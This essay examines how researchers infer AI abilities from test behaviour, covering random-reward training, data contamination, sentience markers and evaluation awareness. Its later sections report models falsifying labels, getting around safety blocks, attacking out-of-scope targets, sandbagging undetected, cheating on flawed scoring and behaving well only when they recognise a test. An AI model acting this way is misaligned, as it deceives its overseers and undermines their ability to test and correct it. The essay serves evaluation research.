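Random rewards, surprisingly, can push a model in a consistent direction. One proposed explanation is clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 and a limit of 20% either way. The upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can restrain only decreases. Random rewards then make the token more likely on balance. A token with a probability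 of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping can restrain both increases and decreases. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

Shao and colleagues identified one such habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, but this increase can't explain the whole 21.4-point gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a model that always used code would have scored 60.9%, a gain of only about 11.5 points.

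Early results also suggested that the benchmark itself was part of the explanation. Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama models or OLMo2, a model with openly available training data. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

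Wu and colleagues tested directly for leaked problems by giving models the first part of a problem and checking whether they could continue it word for word. Given the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", one Qwen model completed the question, which is how many values of n make 2^24 a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. The table shows the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

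| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (released May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A model could hardly do this without having seen many of the problems in training. This doesn't yet show that memory caused the gains from random rewards, since a model may remember problems it can also solve.

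To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions of any length, which no model can have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards improved it steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, was the main cause of the earlier gains.

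The second half of that conclusion is a little too strong. Evaluating a long expression to many decimal places is a different task from solving a competition problem, and a reasoning habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help this model with everything. New problems of the same kind as those in MATH-500 would have made a more decisive test.

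Part of the original gain may also come from overcoming an unhelpful prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without the dialogue format that testers had put around the questions, and that much of the gain from training only brought it back to that level. That part of the gain is hardly evidence of a latent ability, since removing the format was enough to produce it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that training should at least beat a training-free baseline, such as a prompt with worked examples.

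The dispute has continued. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training activates a latent ability in Qwen to retrieve stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, lists clipping, contamination and the model's general strength as competing explanations, and treats the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping rules. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their summary to say that the gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

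#### Gains on problems that cannot have leaked

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. They used generated problems, so leaked answers cannot explain any gains. In copies from early in training, even correct rewards barely helped. In later copies, correct rewards helped but random ones did little. In copies from soon after the developers switched to a more selective mixture of data, a stage called mid-training, random rewards sometimes produced large gains.

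One experiment compared a copy of the model from just before this switch with one from just after it. Both were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the later copy's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier copy never finished above 9.5%. The difference must therefore have come from what the two copies had already learned.

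However, the best run is far from typical. The later copy gained an average of 4.5 points over all 16 runs, but only about 0.4 points over the other 15. Choosing the best run by its test score also introduces some information about which answers are right, but a choice among 16 runs conveys at most 4 bits (2^4 = 16), which is too little to teach arithmetic. The best run is therefore still evidence that the copy already had most of what it needed, although random rewards are an unreliable way to bring it out.

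Mao and colleagues also trained a mid-training copy on prompts that gave an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Because the prompts contained no problems, they couldn't have triggered recall of specific answers. The training probably strengthened a general way of responding to mathematical instructions, which could include reasoning step by step and stating the answer in the required form.

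A gain from random-reward training is good evidence that a model already had whatever improved its score, but much weaker evidence of what that was. On MATH-500, latent reasoning and remembered answers both make a gain likely, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Remembered answers don't help on new problems, so a gain there is better evidence of an ability, though it may be only the ability to follow the format.

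### Learning the trace from descriptions of it

A model can pass a test without having seen the answers if its training text describes how a system that passes would behave. This problem is most familiar from debates about sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. Researchers look for sentience much as they look for the ability to do a task, through behaviour that would be unlikely without it.

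In 2022, the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations with Google's language model LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. In one conversation, LaMDA described "a very deep fear of being turned off". Google called his claims wholly unfounded and fired him for violating its data security policies. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss the case in an essay carried by YFile (2023), York University's news site.

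Scientists look for markers of pain in animals, such as nursing a wound, or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus only when the stimulus is severe enough. Such evidence helped persuade the British government to recognise octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in law. Unlike these animals, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people describing their feelings, so it can produce the same descriptions whether or not it feels anything. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, and stress that it requires no intention to deceive.

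Nonverbal behaviour has the same problem. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when trainee doctors press too hard. The robot registers pressure and produces an expression modelled on a typical human response, so the expression is no evidence of pain. Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker of sentience loses its value as evidence when a system can game it. The marker is then about as probable without sentience as with it, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

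Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* notes that researchers studying animals can make up for the weakness of any single marker by looking for many different ones. This works much less well if one cause could produce them all. Suppose each of three markers has a probability of 0.9 in a sentient system and 0.05 in a non-sentient one. If the markers were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a non-sentient system has learned all three from human text and shows each with probability 0.9. The combined ratio is then only about 10, and adding more markers never raises it above 10, because the 10% chance that the system learned them all remains.

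The same thing can happen with ordinary abilities. People who check their sums often write "let me double-check that", and a model can learn to write the phrase without learning to check anything. A researcher who treated such phrases as evidence of careful reasoning would be making an inference like Lemoine's.

#### Trade-off tests

Researchers can study a model's choices instead of relying on what it writes about its feelings. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted the trade-off marker from animal research. They asked nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points, and told them to score as many points as possible. They also said that choosing 3 would cause a moment of pain, and varied the pain's stated intensity from 1 to 10. Each model answered each version 50 times with a single digit.

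Without the threat of pain, every model always chose 3. When threatened with pain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ mostly chose 3 if the pain was mild and switched to a lower number once the pain passed a certain intensity. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain however mild it was. When the researchers described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ also switched, but went back to choosing 3 for "excruciating" pain, which is hard to explain as a sensible aversion to pain.

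The models reported no feelings, so the test avoids one form of gaming. But human writing also often describes people who accept mild pain for a reward and refuse severe pain, and a model can learn this pattern as easily as it learns to describe a headache. Keeling and colleagues, who include Birch, say that this is not a litmus test for sentience. They conclude only that some models may represent in some detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people.

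*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) criticises the wording of the game, since some models seem to have treated "extremely mild" pain as severe because of the word "extremely". It replaces the vague labels with things that might harm or please a model itself, such as deletion or free time. This removes an ambiguity, but there is plenty of fiction about machines that dread deletion, so the new version may be just as easy to pass by imitation.

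*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) combines the game with interventions on a model's internal activity to find out which components produce the choice. But training on human text could have given the model a representation of pain that guides its choices without the model feeling anything. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) lists ruling out such learned responses as an unsolved problem.

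#### Comparing self-reports with internal activity

Another approach is to ask models whether they are sentient and check their internal activity for signs that they are answering dishonestly. Kaiser and Enderby (2026) did this in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, using models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. They trained probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. In some training examples, they told the model to say yes or no regardless of the truth, so that the probes would learn to detect what the model represented as true and not just what it was about to say.

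On about 50 questions concerning sentience, Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.98 when the question was about humans and 0.16 when it was about the model. The most reliable probe gave similar estimates of 0.98 and 0.09. When Kaiser and Enderby told the model to answer yes to everything, it did, but the probe's estimate for the questions about the model stayed below 0.35. The other two types of probe mostly followed the model's output, and the researchers trust them less.

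These results suggest the denials are sincere. They seem to conflict with a 2025 experiment by Berg and colleagues, in which suppressing features for deception and role-play made Llama-3.3-70B more likely to claim consciousness. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that those features may track compliance with what the model learned in its later training, in which case suppressing them would change what the model represents as true instead of exposing a lie.

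Checking for lies doesn't solve the gaming problem, however. A model could have learned from its training text that language models are not sentient, and it would then sincerely deny being sentient whether or not it was. Kaiser and Enderby treat their results as evidence against sentience in these models, but acknowledge that a truthful model can still lack accurate knowledge of itself. Unless a sentient model would be less likely to learn this denial, the likelihood ratio of a sincere "no" is close to 1, as it is for a sincere "yes" that the model picked up from novels.

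### Training on close relatives of the test

Developers can also train a model on the test or on something much like it, often for good reasons. In test-time reinforcement learning, one of the methods Shao and colleagues examined, a model trains on the test questions without their answers. It answers each question many times and receives a reward for each answer that matches its most common one. This can raise its score considerably, but the score is then a poor guide to how the model would do on questions it had not practised.

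Usually the training is less directly connected to the predicted behaviour. OLMo-2's mid-training data included task-specific material, and random rewards began to work well soon after this material was introduced. The model may have learned to solve such problems, in which case the trace correctly indicates that ability. Or it may have learned only what such questions look like and what form the answers should take. Similarly, if a developer trained a model to make consistent bets and decisions, their consistency would no longer be good evidence that they came from a single degree of belief.

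Models acquire abilities by training on related tasks, so a researcher can't dismiss every success on a task that resembles ones in the training data. She needs some idea of how similar the tasks are.

### When a correct answer counts as a prediction

Machine learning researchers call every output of a model a "prediction". In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) ask whether these outputs are predictions in the philosophers' sense, and adapt White's definitions from theories to trained models. A network's design allows a vast number of weight settings, and training selects one. Pizzochero and Ratti call a correct output for a given input an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction if it did not.

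This seems to make every correct answer to a new question a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti disagree, because they think training selects a model for its fit to patterns rather than to individual inputs. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion that data contain a real pattern if there is a shorter way to describe them than listing every detail. If a new input contains only patterns that the model was trained on, they count the correct answer as an accommodation.

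Their main example is a small network that looks for breast cancer metastases in images of lymph node tissue. They trained it on small image patches from one Dutch hospital. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. These patches share patterns of metastasis with the training data but not patterns of staining. On this account, correct answers about them are therefore partly accommodations and partly predictions. A pure prediction would require an input that shared no patterns with the training data, and the model could be right about such an input only by luck.

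To place an output between the two extremes, Pizzochero and Ratti define a prediction score:

S = (average distance from the input to its k nearest training inputs) / √2

The score uses distances in the network's last internal layer before its answer, where each patch is a list of 512 numbers. Each list is scaled to length 1 and has no negative numbers, so the largest possible distance is √2. The score is therefore 0 for an input that coincides with its nearest training inputs and 1 for one that is as far away as possible.

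With k = 10, the median score for answers about the second hospital was 0.11 when they were correct and 0.19 when they were wrong. No correct answer scored above 0.36. The network tended to be less confident in answers with higher scores (rank correlation −0.85). Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most successful outputs are largely accommodations, and that the outputs most like predictions are the most likely to be wrong.

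Scores were similarly low in ESM-2, a model from Meta with 650 million weights that fills in missing parts of protein sequences. In a test on 300 proteins that had entered a public database five years after the model's training data ended, the median score for correct answers was 0.17. The proteins could be compared with only a sample of the kind of sequences used in training, and the full training set would have given even lower scores.

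#### Problems with the prediction score

The score depends on the network's representation of its inputs, which training shaped to separate the two kinds of tissue. A patch that the network confidently classifies as metastatic tends to be close to the metastatic training patches, while an ambiguous one tends to lie between the two groups. It is therefore unsurprising that higher scores go with lower confidence and more errors. A similar pattern would probably appear in any reasonably good classifier, however its new inputs related to its training data.

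The score was also nearly the same for both hospitals. With k = 1,000, the median for correct answers was 0.18 on new slides from the first hospital and 0.19 on slides from the second. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further evidence that answers about the second hospital's slides are mostly accommodations. But the network may have ignored the difference in staining, in which case an input can be new in ways that the score does not detect.

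More fundamentally, good generalisation can lower the score. In Newton's theory, a falling apple and the orbiting moon follow the same law. The two might be close neighbours in a representation built around that law, so a model trained on apples would get a low prediction score for a correct answer about the moon. Yet this is the kind of success people admire in predictions. Measuring distance independently of the model, for instance from the staining or the raw images, would help to distinguish this case from one in which the new input really was similar to the old ones.

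Pizzochero and Ratti consider a related objection that, by their standard, general relativity's account of how the sun bends starlight might seem to be an accommodation, because it also relied on patterns in earlier data about gravity. They reply that Einstein was also guided by principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, whereas the constraints on a machine-learning model are generic. This distinction is reasonable for their network, but it is a matter of degree. When Liu and colleagues limited an orbit model to a planet's last two positions, they also built in an assumption about physics that did not come from the training data.

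Calling every answer about the first hospital an accommodation also hides the useful distinction between training patches and new slides. Success on new slides from that hospital rules out that the network only memorised its training patches, and Penny's predictions played the same role in Hitchcock and Sober's example. It doesn't rule out reliance on the hospital's staining, because a network that relied on staining would do equally well on those slides. Such a network would probably do badly at the second hospital, so the AUROC of 0.94 there is good evidence against reliance on staining.

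Pizzochero and Ratti reach a similar position. They hold that a trained model gains support by continuing to succeed when its inputs change in ways its training did not cover, even if its answers are still mostly accommodations. Whether or not one accepts the prediction score, the researcher should ask what else could explain the trace if the model lacked the ability, and change the test so that this explanation fails.

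### Tests that training has not covered

The simplest precaution is to use questions written after the model's training data ended, as with AIME 2025. The model can't have memorised those, but it may have seen very similar ones. Pizzochero and Ratti point out that most proteins new to a database are related to old ones, and new exam questions are likely to resemble old ones too. New questions are also useful only for a limited time, because once they are public they can enter the next model's training data.

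Checks for leaked questions need a comparison too. When Wu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the problems exactly, although it could not have seen them, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 10%. The last few words of a problem are sometimes easy to guess, so a completion rate is suspicious only if it is well above the rate on problems that are certainly new.

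A program that generates questions can supply as many new ones as a tester needs. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic generator and Mao and colleagues' synthetic problems both rule out memorised answers. But a developer who has the program can train a model on its output, and the model may then learn a trick that works only for that type of question. The tester can reduce this risk by keeping the generator private, or by holding back whole types of problem instead of individual questions. Generated problems also tend to be narrow, and success at long sums doesn't establish that a model can do mathematics in general.

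Because of the gaming problem, testers need traces that the training text does not describe. Andrews and Birch recommend looking for deep features of a system's computation that it could not pick up by imitating human behaviour. They don't think current theories of consciousness can identify the right features, because scientists developed those theories almost entirely from evidence about humans. They hope to learn which features sentience requires by studying animals in which it evolved independently.

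For ordinary abilities, a researcher can invent the material. No text on the web gives the birthplaces of Kaleem's 156 made-up people or explains which of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random tags marks a reliable definition, so a model could not have produced the right results just from reading about relearning or reliable sources. When researchers cannot invent the material, they could at least estimate how often the trace appears without the ability by testing a comparison model that was trained on similar text but is known to lack the ability.

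Giving up some sensitivity for a test of this kind can be worthwhile. If an unfamiliar version of the trace appears in only 60% of models with the ability, but in 10% of those without it, its likelihood ratio is 6. Seeing it would raise the researcher's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, whereas the familiar version, with a ratio of 1.125, raised it only to 0.22. She would then have to decide how much of the test to publish. Other researchers need the details to check her work, but anything published may soon be in the training data, as Andrews and Birch say of their own essay.

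## Models that recognise the test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in the two. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A prediction about such a model can come true in every test and still be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use. This can happen even if the model never trained on anything like the test, so it is a different problem from tuning to the trace, which makes a model show the predicted behaviour whether or not it has the ability.

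In the invented example, where the trace appeared in 90% of models with the ability and 5% of those without it, a missing trace lowered the probability of the ability from 0.2 to just under 0.03. Suppose that models with the ability recognise the test half the time, and suppress the trace whenever they do. The trace then appears in only 45% of them. Out of 1,000 models, the trace would be missing in 110 of the 200 with the ability and 760 of the 800 without it. A missing trace therefore lowers the probability only to 110/870, or about 0.13. Seeing the trace would still be good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.45/0.05 = 9. This kind of concealment weakens the evidence from a missing trace more than the evidence from a visible one, unlike tuning, which weakens the evidence from a visible trace.

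Recognising a test also affects alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The worry is that a model might behave well only when it takes the situation to be a test. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from alignment tests rather than ability tests.

### Spoken and unspoken recognition

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and they sometimes mention the test there. OpenAI's o3, for example, occasionally wrote "This looks like a test of alignment". Researchers can easily count such remarks, usually by having another model read the reasoning. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers then have to infer this from the model's internal activity, for instance with a probe.

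Both measures are hard to validate. A probe might respond to the model recognising a test, or only to unusually tidy prompts, which are common in tests. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking such a measure requires data from real use, which testers don't have before a model's release.

### Low rates of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, a developer's description of a model and its test results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had access to a nearly final version for three days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of one simulated research task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs.

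This large apparent improvement is hard to interpret because Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Across Apollo's tests, it did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning. Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and so little time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

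If the 41.1% rate applied to the labelling task, and Astra never falsified labels when its reasoning mentioned a test, all 17 cases would come from the other 5,890 runs, a rate of still only about 0.29%. Recognition that Astra did not write down could hide far more misbehaviour. If Astra had recognised the test in 99% of runs, mostly without writing it down, and had behaved well in all of them, the 17 cases would come from the remaining 100 runs, and its rate of misbehaviour when it did not recognise a test would be 17%. This is an extreme case, but counting remarks in the reasoning can't rule it out.

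Testers can also make a test harder to recognise by building it from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which a new model continues real conversations with an earlier one. OpenAI did this with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using another model to imitate the software tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol.

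Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these simulated cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer flags than Sol, so stated recognition of a test doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI also gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the simulation appeared quite realistic, at least to this judge.

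### Tests built after training

A test can be new to a model and still be recognisable as a test. On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify that it had built two of its alignment tests after Astra's training. In one, an automatic safety check has just blocked an action, and the model has to decide what to do next. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model meets a warning or restriction in its working environment. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

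The revision gave a more qualified account of a third test, which uses a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave. The model attempts extremely difficult hacking challenges, with an improper shortcut available outside the assigned target. OpenAI developed this test after an incident in which earlier models misbehaved on similar problems. OpenAI did not build training tasks to target the test, but Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

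A model can't have practised on a test built after its training, but it may still realise during the test that it is being tested. OpenAI warned that the absence of failures in these tests does not establish that Astra would behave reliably in other settings.

### When recognition makes behaviour worse

A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse, because it assumes its actions have no real consequences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Everything was simulated, so the attacks did no harm.

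Astra's reasoning often considered the possibility that it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were not real, the result would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then exceeded their instructions. A model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation would still be dangerous if it mistook a real environment for one.

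The effect can depend on what a model thinks the test is for. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose in their reasoning. For example, a model might proceed despite a warning because it mistook a test of caution for one of persistence.

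An experiment by Hsu and Arnesen supports this explanation. When they told a model only that it was being evaluated, its success rate did not change significantly. When they also told it what the evaluation was testing, the rate changed substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong. The share of transcripts that mention a test is therefore a poor measure of how far off the results are, or even of whether they are too good or too bad. Testers also need to know what the model took the test to reward.

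### Reasoning about how the answer will be graded

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario a model is in. The word comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For example, a model is metagaming if it follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation. It can do this in training, in a test or in ordinary use, and it doesn't need a view about which of these it is in. It can also be wrong about what will be rewarded.

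The researchers followed o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In ability tests, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, since in one scenario metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

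By the end of this stage, it was often hard to say what the model believed about its situation. In one transcript, it speculated about how its answer would be scored and referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". In others, it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. It increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, and it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a loose term for anything related to deception, evaluation or alignment. The model may not have consistently distinguished between being in a test and being in training.

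How often a model writes about being tested also depends on its incentives. In one scenario, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its release. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. The model had the same information about being tested in both versions, but its reasoning about the evaluation became more common during training only in the first, where it had a reason to score badly. A low count of such remarks may therefore mean only that recognising the test did not affect the model's choice.

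Further training can remove the remarks without necessarily removing the reasoning behind them. In a scenario that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of this stage to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or not to write down its thoughts about oversight. The OpenAI study could not distinguish these explanations. In a scenario with an impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

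In the Astra card, OpenAI suggests treating tests that provoke metagaming much like tests whose questions leaked into the training data. This seems a sensible warning, but some metagaming does not distort the result. In the honeypot test, Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the assigned problem was deliberately impossible, which has little to do with the planted shortcut. OpenAI therefore also counts cases where reasoning about oversight seems to have led to the behaviour the test measures. It has another model read the reasoning to identify these cases, and acknowledges that this does not establish cause and effect.

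### Suppressing recognition inside the model

An intervention can provide better evidence of cause and effect. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, weakening its internal representation of being in a test should make it behave worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes finding directions in the model's internal activity that are linked to evaluation awareness, suppressing them while the model runs, and repeating the tests. Anthropic applied this method to automated audits of the model's behaviour, tests of harmful actions, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology knowledge.

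The biology questions are the most relevant to latent capabilities. As with adding noise to the weights, a clear rise in the score would suggest that the model had been sandbagging, and a fall would suggest that the intervention had damaged it. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a model could get 80% but deliberately scores 70% when it recognises a test. If suppression ends the sandbagging but also does enough damage to lower the score by 10 points, the score stays at 70%. Testers could estimate the damage separately by suppressing random directions to the same extent, or by using questions that the model has no reason to get wrong deliberately.

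Anthropic had found a marked effect on behaviour in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that the company selected features that had become much more prominent during the model's alignment training. Several responded to content such as fiction, machine-written text, and fake or suspicious content. Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content made the model say much less often that it was being tested, and increased misaligned behaviour. One would expect this if the model had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests.

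There are at least two other explanations. Suppressing the features may have undone some of the model's alignment training, since Anthropic chose features that had grown during it. The changes did make Sonnet 4.5 more like its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. A feature for suspicious content also probably has uses outside tests, such as noticing a forged email. Without it, a model might follow a harmful instruction because it no longer noticed anything wrong, and this would count as misalignment in the test. More misbehaviour is likely under each of these explanations, so the increase alone does little to distinguish them.

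Comparing test-like scenarios with real conversations could help show what suppression does. If it only removes recognition of the test, it should change behaviour in scenarios that look like tests and have little effect on real conversations, where there is no test to recognise. If it damages the model or undoes its training, behaviour should get worse in both. A commenter on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, doubts that controls can fully solve the problem, because suppression may alter a model's performance in ways that are hard to measure. The thread also includes a complaint that Anthropic has not rerun all of its alignment tests with recognition suppressed.

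### The latest Claude models

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For the system card, Anthropic looked for cases where the model recognised a test, whether or not it said so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice.

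*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for the earlier models Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. A transcript gets a lower score if the model recognised the test but this had no apparent effect on its choices, so Mythos 5.2 may have recognised the test in more than 43% of its transcripts.

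Cheema's main complaint is that the card contains little or no information about how recognition changed the model's behaviour. This gap is serious because recognition could make a model more careful or, as AISI worried with Astra, more reckless. The score also depends on a judge's reading of the internal activity, and a judge may see a plausible link between recognition and a choice the model would have made anyway. Suppressing recognition in the same scenarios would test whether the choice depended on it.

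*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models were given an opportunity to cheat in a scenario, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An openly labelled test would therefore be a reasonable guide to how often Fable 5.1 cheats without the label in this scenario, but would greatly understate the rate for Fable 5.2.

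The result seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that telling a model about an evaluation makes no significant difference. But peralice's line also stated what the benchmark measured, which is closer to specifying the evaluation's purpose. The experiment used only one scenario, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. Its good behaviour in more obvious traps may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves when an opportunity to cheat does not look like a trap.

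### Less informative reasoning

Much of this evidence depends on models writing down what guides their behaviour, and they may be doing so less. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when OpenAI instructed it to. A monitor's failure to find sandbagging is therefore weaker evidence that there is none, although a model's ability to underperform when instructed is not evidence that it tends to do so spontaneously.

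In December 2026, AISI reported a similar trend across the advanced models it tests before release. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If models come to write down less of their reasoning about tests, they could say less often that they recognise a test, even while recognising tests more often.
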